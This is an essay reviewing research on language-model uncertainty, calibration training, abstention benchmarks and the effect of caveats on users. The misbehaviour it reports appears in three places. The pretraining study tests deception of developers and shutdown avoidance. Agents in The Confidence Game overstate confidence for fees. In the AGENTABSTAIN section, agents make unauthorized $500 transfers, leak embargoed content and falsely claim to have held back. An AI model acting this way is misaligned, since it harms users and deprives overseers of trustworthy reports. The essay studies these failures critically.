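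Descriptions also affected what a model learned later. Berglund and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B to write film reviews as Pangolin, giving up to one point for a positive review and ten points for writing in German. A model previously trained on descriptions of Pangolin soon wrote in German 88% of the time. A model trained without those descriptions never wrote in German, so it never received the larger reward.

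Descriptions can have stronger effects when they are part of a model's initial training. In the online essay *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, TurnTrout (2025) suggested that text about badly behaved AI might make models behave badly. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only the text about AI. They then gave the models scenarios with two options, one of which was misaligned, such as deceiving the developers or avoiding shutdown. The documents they added about AI made up about 1% of the training text and covered situations like those in some of the test scenarios, but not the others.

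| Training text | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and the benefit lasted through assistant training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the assistant built on ordinary text chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one trained on documents about well-behaved AI. The effect of documents about misaligned AI was less lasting, and after assistant training the model trained on them was less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to a bad behaviour may make it easier to train away.

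The large amount of text saying that language models hallucinate could teach a new model to be careful, or that AI assistants make things up. Nobody seems to have published a test of this, and the experiments on misaligned choices can't settle it. A model can pick the honest option in a scenario because it has learned that AI assistants do so, but it can't recall a fact it never learned, whatever it has read about assistants. Descriptions of assistants could still change whether it guesses or admits that it doesn't know.

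By analogy with the results above, training a model on documents in which an assistant notices and admits gaps in its knowledge would probably help more than removing every mention of hallucination. The documents would also need to show the assistant simply answering when it knows the answer. Otherwise the model might learn to hold back on everything, like the models that Wu and colleagues trained on the reactions of people who felt incapable.

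Documents that quote hallucinations as bad examples carry another risk, because a model may learn the hallucination without learning that it is false. In *Negation Neglect*, an online discussion of experiments on this problem, one of the researchers compares their setup to retracted scientific papers, which usually carry a notice at the top. In rough early tests, models sometimes repeated a retracted paper's findings. A model could learn an invented citation the same way from an article warning about it.

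Developers can also have a model write the descriptions itself. *Open Character Training* (2025) first trains a model to imitate a desired character, then trains it further on 12,000 of its own reflections and conversations with itself. The second step is meant to fill in details that the original description leaves out. The paper measures which traits the model prefers to express. A model could score higher on caution by this measure without getting better at choosing when to be cautious.

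### Training on graded answers

In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) argued that prompts alone couldn't produce good confidence estimates but that training on graded answers could. They worked with LLaMA-2 and Mistral models of 7 to 13 billion parameters and trained a small add-on for each to predict whether the model's answers were right. Training on about 1,000 graded answers was enough to beat the prompts they tried, and worked almost as well as training on 20,000.

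Adding a training term that kept the model's predictions close to those of the original model improved calibration much more than discrimination. ECE fell from 0.299 to 0.108, while AUROC rose only from 0.702 to 0.716.

To find out what the add-on had learned, Kapoor and colleagues replaced the model's answers in the training data with wrong ones but kept the original grades. The add-on could then learn only which questions the model tended to fail. It still did surprisingly well, though clearly worse than with the real answers. Mistral 7B could also learn to predict LLaMA-2 7B's mistakes better than LLaMA-2 7B could. So most of what these add-ons learned was about questions and answers in general, and Xiao and colleagues later found the same for larger models.

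### A reward for stating the true probability

The add-on was separate from the model that gave the answers. Reinforcement learning can train one model to do both, but the usual reward is one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, whatever confidence the model states. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a Brier term to this reward. If $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence, the model receives

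$$R = z-(q-z)^2$$

A right answer given with 90% confidence earns 0.99. A wrong one loses 0.81 at 90% confidence, but only 0.01 at 10%.

Suppose an answer has a probability $p$ of being right. With probability $p$ the model earns $1-(1-q)^2$, and with probability $1-p$ it loses $q^2$. On average it earns

$$p\,[1-(1-q)^2]-(1-p)\,q^2 = p^2-(q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero when $q=p$ and lowers the reward for any other $q$, so stating the true probability is always best. If that probability is 60%, the model's average reward is 0.36 if it states 60%, but 0.27 if it states 90% or 30%. The remaining term, $p^2$, grows with $p$, so the model should also give the answer most likely to be right.

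The reward needs both the point for a right answer and the Brier penalty. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by deliberately answering wrongly with 0% confidence. Replacing the Brier penalty with a logarithmic one would create the same problem, even with the point for a right answer. A model whose best answer has a 60% chance of being right would average about −0.07 by giving that answer with 60% confidence, but zero by making a deliberate mistake with 0% confidence. The Brier penalty avoids this because it is never larger than the point for a right answer.

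The reward also favours discrimination, meaning higher stated confidence on answers that are more likely to be right. The model in the example, which gets 60 of 100 questions right, earns an average of 0.27 by stating 90% every time and 0.36 by stating 60% every time. If it can tell the easier questions from the harder ones, it can earn 0.42 by stating 80% on the easier ones and 30% on the harder ones.

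Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark where each answer depends on two paragraphs of text. Before training, they removed one or both of the paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. They then tested the model on new questions of this kind and on six other benchmarks.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other benchmarks, ECE | Other benchmarks, AUROC |
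|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward for correctness, plus a separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Reward with Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The Brier term changed the model's confidence differently for right and wrong answers, with almost no loss of accuracy. HotpotQA may overstate the method's benefit because a missing paragraph is an unusually obvious reason for doubt, but AUROC also improved on the other benchmarks. Calibration transferred to them less well, with an average error of 0.21. The trained model also sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers when the researchers sampled several answers to the same question.

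The results were weaker on mathematics. The model trained with the Brier term had an AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.78 for the separate classifier. The model matched the classifier when it was first trained to imitate written analyses of uncertainty, but its average accuracy on other subjects then fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

The researchers also compared the reward with a prompt. Asking the model trained only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier term had an ECE of only 0.09 even when told to skip that analysis. Asking the model to reflect therefore helped little without the training, but the prompt didn't describe the model's weaknesses, so this doesn't test the effect of a self-description.

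### Learning to state low confidence

The same reward doesn't always improve discrimination. Wang and colleagues found that after this training, Qwen3-8B's average confidence was only 9.7% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, although its success rate was 39.1% lower.

They trace this to how reinforcement learning works. The method adjusts a model according to the rewards for outputs it has tried, and Qwen3-8B almost never tried a low confidence. If a model states a particular confidence with probability $\pi_i$, the strength of the push towards or away from it is

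$$\pi_i\,(u_i-J)$$

where $u_i$ is the average reward for stating that confidence and $J$ is the model's average reward overall. Suppose the model states 30% once in a thousand times. Even if 30% would earn far more than its usual 90%, the push towards 30% is only a thousandth of the difference. The model therefore mostly moves between the high values it already uses.

Before reinforcement learning begins, they train the model on examples with a wide range of confidence levels. They sample 50 responses to each question and set each response's target confidence halfway between the success rate on the question and the grade for that response. If the model solves a problem in 20 of 50 attempts, the right responses get a target of 70% and the wrong ones 20%. The average target is still 40%, the true success rate, but the model also learns to separate good attempts from bad ones. They train it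 to copy the reasoning only from right responses so that it doesn't learn bad mathematics. This preparation improved calibration and discrimination for five confidence rewards, while accuracy stayed about the same.

A lack of low-confidence examples also explains Cacioli's negative result for Gemma 3 4B. His registered plan was to train only on questions where the model's most frequent answer was right. This left 1,107 of 2,000 questions, most with a confidence target of 95%, and the model learned to output 95% confidence almost every time. AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, about the same as for the control with shuffled targets, and accuracy fell by 7.6 percentage points. Under the plan's rules, the project should have stopped there.

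The filter was meant to protect accuracy by keeping wrong answers out of the training data, but accuracy fell by about as much in the successful run without the filter. Even in that run, the model's stated confidence reflected only part of the information in its network. It had an AUROC of 0.774, while a probe on the original Gemma's hidden states had reached 0.837.

Cacioli's test on exam questions is harder to interpret. Accuracy rose from 54% to 77%, while AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616. A model is unlikely to learn that much about exam subjects from 2,000 trivia questions, so the training probably changed how it wrote its answers. Accuracy in the shuffled control was 56%, but his program could parse only 66 of the control model's 498 answers, so the comparison is unreliable.

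### Deciding before answering

Someone choosing between a small model and a larger, more expensive one needs to know in advance whether the small one can answer the question correctly. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained six small open models to either solve a question or pass it to a stronger system. They first had each model try every question five times to see which ones it could solve. They then compared two training methods. One trained the model to imitate the correct decision, and the other used reinforcement learning to reward the model for reaching that decision after some written reasoning.

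Training can change what a model is able to solve, so the researchers measured its abilities again afterwards and judged its decisions against the new results. They scored the decisions with macro F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing solvable and unsolvable questions. A perfect score is 1, and a model that always makes the same decision scores below 0.5. These are the results for mathematics:

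| Model | F1 before training | F1 after imitation | Solving ability kept | F1 after reinforcement learning | Solving ability kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.53 | 0.40 | 10.5% | 0.80 | 98.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.51 | 0.41 | 13.3% | 0.80 | 100.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 | 0.76 | 89.2% | 0.77 | 101.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.51 | 0.73 | 84.3% | 0.75 | 100.9% |
| OLMo2-7B | 0.74 | 0.30 | 2.1% | 0.89 | 101.9% |
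| OLMo2-13B | 0.67 | 0.28 | 3.0% | 0.89 | 100.8% |

Imitation nearly destroyed the mathematical ability of four models. They had learned to match a record of their earlier abilities, which the training itself made inaccurate. Adding written reasons to the examples prevented most of the damage, though the models still lost 10% to 17% of their solving ability on average. Reinforcement learning preserved that ability almost completely. Reinforcement learning's lead in self-assessment was smaller on science questions, and for Qwen3-14B imitation with written reasons scored higher (0.61 against 0.57).

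The share of questions a model attempts can be a misleading measure of its self-knowledge. After imitating a stronger model's reasons, Qwen3-4B chose to solve 82.4% of the mathematics questions, almost the same as the share it could solve (81.8%). But only 79.0% of its decisions about which questions to attempt were correct, compared with 81.8% if it had attempted them all. After reinforcement learning, 87.8% of its decisions were correct.

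The definition of "can solve" was generous for mathematics, where one right answer in five attempts was enough. A model that gets a problem right 20% of the time has a 67% chance of meeting that standard, so a correct decision to go ahead doesn't mean the answer will probably be right.

Yang and colleagues also found that prompts alone didn't produce reliable self-assessment. This and the modest effect of asking for an analysis of uncertainty support Kapoor and colleagues' claim for small open models, although prompts have improved how faithfully models express their uncertainty. The claim looks too strong for the newest large models. Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash separated right trivia answers from wrong ones very well when Meyer and colleagues simply asked for a confidence score. The models' developers may have trained them to do this, which would explain why prompting worked.

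Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) trained a model differently in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*. They made many copies of the model, added a little random noise to each copy's parameters, tested the copies, and moved the model's parameters towards those of the copies that scored best. Each copy had to answer a trivia question and, in a separate conversation, say whether it knew the answer. It earned one point for a right answer and another if its "yes" or "no" matched whether it had answered correctly.

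This reward gives a model no reason to fail on purpose, because a model that says "no" earns one point whether its answer is right or wrong. That also means it gains nothing by trying hard on a question it expects to fail. Under the Brier reward, even a small chance of being right raises the expected reward.

The researchers measured discrimination with $d'$, as Kanaan and colleagues did for warnings. Across five small models, it rose from a range of 0.04–0.64 to 0.89–1.02. If confidence follows a normal curve, a $d'$ of 1 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.76. Accuracy rose for four of the models and fell by one point for the other, so the gain didn't come from giving up on questions.

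Part of the improvement could still come from the model recognizing which kinds of question are difficult. To test this, Park and colleagues first taught a model made-up facts and then trained it on real trivia. The model got better at recognizing which of the made-up facts it knew, although it had never practised judging its knowledge of them. Knowing which trivia questions are hard can't easily explain this improvement.

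The small models ended up level with GPT-5.2 (0.94) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.95), but they had trained on questions from the same benchmark. Claude marked 18% of the questions as unknown, then answered 82% of those correctly. To correct this underconfidence, training on graded answers would have to make Claude more confident on those questions, which a warning about mistakes would not do.

### Rewarding agreement without checking answers

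Grading answers takes work, so some researchers have tried to avoid it. In *KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025), a model invents tasks that it considers feasible or infeasible for itself, then judges each task eight times. The reward is the share of judgments that agree with the majority. If seven of the eight judgments are "feasible", the reward is 0.875, whether or not the model can do the task.

With the method, Llama 3.1 8B's judgments matched its original labels 43.1% of the time, up from 33.6%. Kale and Dhami describe this as a 28% gain, which is the relative increase. Qwen2.5-7B improved from 39.2% to 48.3%. On SelfAware, F1 rose from 56% to 63% for Llama and from 62% to 68% for Qwen.

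These results show that the models became more consistent, but not that they learned where they make mistakes. A model that is confident it can do long division but always gets it wrong would receive the full reward. SelfAware doesn't test this either, because its unanswerable questions are ones nobody can answer, not ones this model gets wrong. The models also raised their rewards by inventing very easy or needlessly complicated tasks, which the researchers had to filter out.

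### Why tests reward guessing

Even perfect self-knowledge may not stop a model from guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that hallucination persists partly because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know", so developers who train and choose models by these scores encourage guessing.

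Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues checked give credit only for correct answers, so a wrong answer scores the same as "I don't know." This favors models that guess. For example, two models might both know the answers to 80 of 100 questions, recognize that they don't know the other 20, and have a 10% chance of guessing each of those correctly. If one says "I don't know" to those 20 and the other guesses, the first scores 80, while the second scores 82 on average and ranks higher, despite giving about 18 wrong answers.

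"Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives an example of a model guessing despite an instruction not to. When asked for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors, and told to answer only if it knew, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The disagreement between the answers was a sign that the model didn't know the date, but the model didn't use that sign.

Their remedy is to change the scoring of existing tests and state the new rule in the prompt. Each question would tell the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident. A right answer would earn one point, "I don't know" would earn nothing, and a mistake would lose $t/(1-t)$ points. A model whose answer has a probability $p$ of being right should then answer when

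$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}>0$$

which is true exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The paper prints 2 points for 75%, which doesn't match its own formula.) With a threshold of 75%, the guessing model in the example would score 28, and the one that admits its ignorance would still score 80.

Stating the threshold matters because a hidden penalty would favour whichever model happened to be cautious enough. With the rule in the prompt, one model can do best at every threshold by answering more questions when the penalty for mistakes is small and fewer when it is large. Evaluators can check this by comparing the numbers of right and wrong answers at each threshold, without asking for a confidence score.

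Stating a penalty for wrong answers doesn't seem to be enough to make existing models act on their confidence. In both *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* and the tests by Ghosh and colleagues, models facing such a penalty made little use of their stated confidence when deciding whether to answer.

This is only weak evidence against the proposal, because developers trained those models under the old incentives. A stated penalty could work better if developers also trained models on it, just as Lamb and colleagues' agents used budget updates better once training penalized overspending.

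It would still not give a model knowledge it lacks. If a model is right 80% of the time and can't distinguish its correct answers from its incorrect ones, its best response to a 90% threshold is to decline every question.

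## Whether hedges match what models do and help the people who read them

A model that hedges has a reason to look something up, ask a question or decline the task. If it does these things no more often than when it expresses certainty, its hedge is useful only to the person reading it. The hedge helps that person only if they trust the doubtful answers less without losing trust in the sound ones.

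### Betting, searching and backing down

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, compared seven models' stated confidence with their actions. The models included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three smaller open models.

In a betting test, each model estimated the chance of a future event, then bet on it at market odds from a forecasting site. A model that estimates 70% when the market odds imply 50% should bet that the event will happen. Each model bet at most 79% of the time on the side its own estimate favoured, and the GPT models bet against their estimates more often than not. Misunderstanding the rules can't explain this for the stronger models, because GPT-4o and both Gemini models bet exactly the right amount on a fair coin when the market put heads at 25%. Seeing the market price could reasonably change a model's estimate, since the price is evidence,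 but an estimate that moved part of the way from 70% towards 50% would still favour the same side, which would explain a smaller bet but not a bet on the other side.

Another test used trivia questions, such as which drink Pope Clement VIII approved for Christians. In a separate conversation, Pal and colleagues let the model search for the answer but told it to do so only if it was unsure. Most models searched somewhat more often when their confidence was low, but the open model Mistral's written confidence was almost unrelated to whether it searched. The researchers also told models that their answers were incorrect, to see whether they gave up doubtful answers more readily than confident ones. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were best at this, and the Gemini models were no better than the small open ones.

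Better-calibrated models were hardly more consistent. The correlation between calibration and consistency averaged 0.17 across the tests, though seven models are too few for a firm conclusion.

A prompt could improve consistency a little. In the test where the researchers challenged answers, they told the open models to stick to confident beliefs and be flexible about the others. This raised the consistency score, which runs from −1 to +1, by 0.12 when they measured confidence by agreement among repeated answers. Asking the models to add a percentage to their first answer raised it by 0.19. But telling them to answer briefly, which has nothing to do with confidence, raised it by 0.10, so any change to the prompt may have produced part of these gains.

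*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* reports that instructions helped even less. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference. The researchers then decided for the models, declining questions whenever stated confidence was too low to justify risking the penalty for a mistake. On a set of very hard questions with penalties of 10 to 100 points, this raised GPT-5-nano's average score, scaled by the penalty, from −0.69 to just below zero. All ten models improved, but all stayed below zero, which is the score for declining every question. Most of the gain must therefore have come from answering fewer questions, and the models' confidence was still too high to identify answers worth the risk.

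Other experiments find a closer match between what models say and what they do. The models that Barkan and colleagues tested mostly accepted or declined contracts in line with their own estimates. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) examines decisions that depend on an unknown yes-or-no fact. It concludes that stated probabilities are fairly good measures of the beliefs that predict action, especially in highly capable models. Pal and colleagues tested older models and asked for confidence and action separately, which makes consistency harder.

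*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) suggests how both kinds of result could be true. If a model's confidence mainly reflects how committed it is to an answer, that confidence may predict whether the model will act on the answer but reveal little about whether the answer is right.

Asking for clarification is a less drastic response to doubt than declining. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tests whether models ask when they are unsure, using instructions to place a piece that don't always make clear which piece the person means. In the version with images, all three models asked more questions when their own estimates were spread over more possibilities. But GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 asked so rarely that the researchers couldn't tell whether their questions came at the right moments.

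A model can misreport its confidence even when it knows how likely it is to be right. In *The Confidence Game* (2026), researchers told an agent its true chance of being right on each task, let it choose what confidence to report, and gave it a fee if the user then delegated the task. The agent reported high confidence on 56% of the hard tasks, where its true chance was low. Because overstatement was profitable, this figure is weak evidence about ordinary conversations. It is more relevant to systems in which agents compete for work.

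### Knowing when not to act

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents stop when they should, using 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. The agent can go ahead with one task in each pair. The other task is the same except for one problem, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or conflicting evidence, so the agent should decline or ask a question. In one such task, an agent must write a briefing from a document that the user believes is the approved 2024 version, but the official register gives the year as 2025.

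An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random would average at most 25%. Extra caution therefore helps only if it falls on the right tasks, so the pairing tests for the same thing as a differential shift in confidence.

| Agent | Acted when it should | Declined when it should | Both correct |
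|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.7 tied for first place, though one was readier to act and the other readier to decline. If success on one task in a pair had no bearing on success on the other, the average agent would get about 48% of pairs right (0.806 × 0.591), close to the actual 45.7%. Being able to do a task doesn't seem to help an agent notice when it shouldn't. Agents also weren't much more careful when a mistake would change something. They refused or asked a question in 63% of the flawed tasks that involved actions such as sending money, and in 62% of those that only involved providing information.

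Some of the failures look like performative disclaimers. GPT-5.4 read out a label marking a document as confidential and under embargo, then reproduced the protected content. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acknowledged that a required verification tool was missing, then made unauthorized \$500 transfers. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the flawed tasks, agents acted and then claimed to have held back. Such a claim is worse than no hedge because the user may not look for the damage.

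When the problem only came to light during the work, 74% of the failures happened after the agent had received the result that revealed it. These agents carried on despite specific evidence of the problem, so they didn't need a reminder that they could be wrong.

The benchmark is strict about what counts as declining. Liu and colleagues count it as a failure when an agent takes no harmful action but also doesn't refuse or ask anything, which happened in 17.8% of the flawed tasks. Each model attempted each task only once, and another model judged the replies. Even so, agents went ahead without any refusal in 19.7% of the flawed tasks, which is too often for work that nobody checks.

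### Which answers to check

How much caveats help a reader depends on which answers have them. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 20 wrong. If it puts a caveat on every answer, a reader with time to check only 25 can't use the caveats to choose which ones. The reader has to pick at random and will find five errors on average, leaving 15.

If the model instead puts a caveat on only 25 answers, including 15 of the wrong ones, the error rate is 60% among those answers and about 7% (5 of 75) among the rest. A reader who checks only the 25 finds 15 errors and misses the other five. Counting a caveat as lower confidence gives an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.5 when every answer has one.

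Using fewer caveats isn't enough to show readers which answers are more likely to be wrong. If the model had a 20% error rate and added caveats to 25 answers at random, about five of those would be wrong, and the error rate would be about the same for answers without caveats.

Some models can probably place caveats better than at random. Meyer and colleagues had DeepSeek Flash write five claims about each of 20 people and state its confidence in each claim. Average confidence was 92% for claims that Wikipedia supported and 83% for those it contradicted, and confidence separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.88. Only five claims were contradicted, though, and the model gave one of them at least 90% confidence, so a rule that added caveats only below 90% would have missed it.

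### How readers react to uncertain wording

People respond strongly to doubt expressed in the answer itself. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on answers that began "I'm sure it's" 88% of the time, but only 4% of the time when they began "I'm not sure, maybe it's". The percentages seem to rest on about 25 judgments per phrase, which is too few to interpret small differences, but this difference is very large. An unnecessary hedge of this kind could lead a reader to reject a correct answer.

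Hedges may also have more effect in the first person. In 2024 Kim and colleagues tested a medical search engine whose answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" or "It's not clear, but". The first-person wording made people agree less with the system and answer more accurately, while the impersonal wording had weaker effects.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of a model's uncertainty reaches its readers. Participants saw questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, all old models by now, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Their estimates separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal probabilities. The explanations therefore left out much of what the models could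 have conveyed about their uncertainty.

Longer explanations made things worse, because people trusted them more but were no better at judging whether the answers were right. In a further experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write each explanation to sound sure, somewhat sure or not sure. They then kept only the ratings where this wording matched the model's internal probability. In those ratings, readers were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is good evidence for selective hedging, although nobody in the experiment used a model that hedged selectively.

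Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved participants' judgments, but it didn't make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. Most had no specialist knowledge, and knowing that an answer is doubtful is of limited use to someone who can't find a better one. Across these experiments, participants were right 33% of the time when they overruled the model, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions.

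*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, whereas sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones. A model that is unsure of a date may therefore help its reader more by linking to a page that gives the date than by wording its hedge more carefully.

### Standing notices

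Many chatbots show a permanent notice that they can make mistakes. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed experiments on how people use AI advice and found that general warnings like these had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one experiment, medical students who saw the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" were no less likely to take its diagnostic advice than students who saw no notice.

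A more specific notice can change how people see a chatbot without changing its influence on them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to take the user's side. A banner saying the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. Banners warning that it might agree with users even when they were wrong lowered trust slightly, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But people who saw these warnings were about as sure they were right, and about as willing to repair the relationship, as people who saw no banner.

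The experiment doesn't rule out a small benefit, since its margins of error include effects of up to about 0.2 standard deviations. It also can't show whether the warnings made people more selective, because everyone talked to the same flattering chatbot.

The best evidence for a standing notice comes from *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024). The researchers gave 400 people difficult reasoning questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT). Participants answered, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. Half of the advice was deliberately wrong. For some participants, every piece of advice ended with the same reminder to verify it. Others saw the words the model was least certain of highlighted in red or pink. The table covers cases where the advice differed from the participant's first answer.

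| | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% |
| Same reminder on all advice | 71% | 44% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |

The reminder seems to have made people more selective about which advice they followed, even though the same reminder came with both right and wrong advice. They had already worked through the question, so they had their own evidence for judging the advice, and the reminder may have prompted them to compare the model's reasoning with theirs. When the task was to guess how many beans were in a jar, which people couldn't check, the reminder didn't clearly make them more selective.

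Highlighting was more specific, but it mostly made people follow less advice of both kinds. A targeted caveat needs to mark something the reader can use, and these highlights may have marked style as much as doubtful claims, because a model can be uncertain about a word when several synonyms would fit.

The reminder result is fragile because each person answered only two LSAT questions, and the gain was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04) in a study with many comparisons. Bo and colleagues also warn that people may stop noticing a reminder they see every day.

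A notice might even increase trust. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), which surveyed 52 people, found that some took an AI disclaimer as a sign of honesty. This evidence is weak because participants who saw no disclaimer still rated the disclaimer's influence on them at 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.40 for a disclaimer in bold, which means many of them must have been rating something else.

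### The dispute over blanket caveats

One argument for putting the same caveat on every answer is that any answer can be wrong, and a model can't flag mistakes it doesn't recognize. In the example with 25 caveats, five of the 75 answers without one are still wrong, and a reader may take the missing caveat as a guarantee. A general notice would warn readers about those five too. It is also easy to add, and people who are new to chatbots may not know that a fluent answer can be invented.

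Critics can accept all of this and still object that a true statement doesn't protect people who don't act on it. The medical students took advice just as readily with the notice as without it. Ibrahim and colleagues worry that warnings give a false sense of protection, a particular risk when legislators are considering making them compulsory. A company or regulator may treat the problem as solved when only people's opinion of the chatbot has changed.

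Critics also say that blanket caveats make it harder to see where a model is really uncertain. Suppose the model in the example adds its caveat to another 50 answers, three of them wrong. The error rate among answers with a caveat falls from 60% to 24%, and the reader now has 75 answers to check instead of 25. The model still has the same information about its mistakes, but its caveats no longer convey most of it to the reader.

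The best reply is that general caveats obscure specific doubts only when the two look the same. A model can still say in its answer that it is unsure of a particular date, even if a fixed notice appears under the chat window. Some models' confidence also does little to distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones. If a model is no more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, caveats on selected answers would mislead readers about which answers to doubt, and a general notice would be more honest.

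Removing blanket caveats also doesn't produce selective ones. eMarketer's *Chatbots scale back their medical advice warnings* describes a study of 500 health questions and 1,500 medical images, in which only about 1% of the models' 2025 outputs contained a disclaimer that the model wasn't qualified to give medical advice. The study didn't count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer, so some of the other answers may have contained more useful warnings. But the figure is no evidence that warnings had become more common in the answers that needed them.

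A middle course is to tell readers where a system tends to fail. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment in which descriptions of an AI system's typical errors helped people catch its mistakes and rely on it more appropriately in three areas. Readers can compare their own question with such a description, just as a model can compare a question with its record broken down by subject.

The last objection is that a caveat shifts responsibility from the company to the user. Defenders can answer that courts don't always allow this. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer misleading information, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible, although the correct information was elsewhere on its website. But courts in several countries have penalized lawyers for filing AI-invented citations. A lawyer can look up a case and has a professional duty to do so. An airline passenger has much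 less reason to suspect that one part of the company's website contradicts another, and a warning that the chatbot can make mistakes wouldn't tell her which part to believe.
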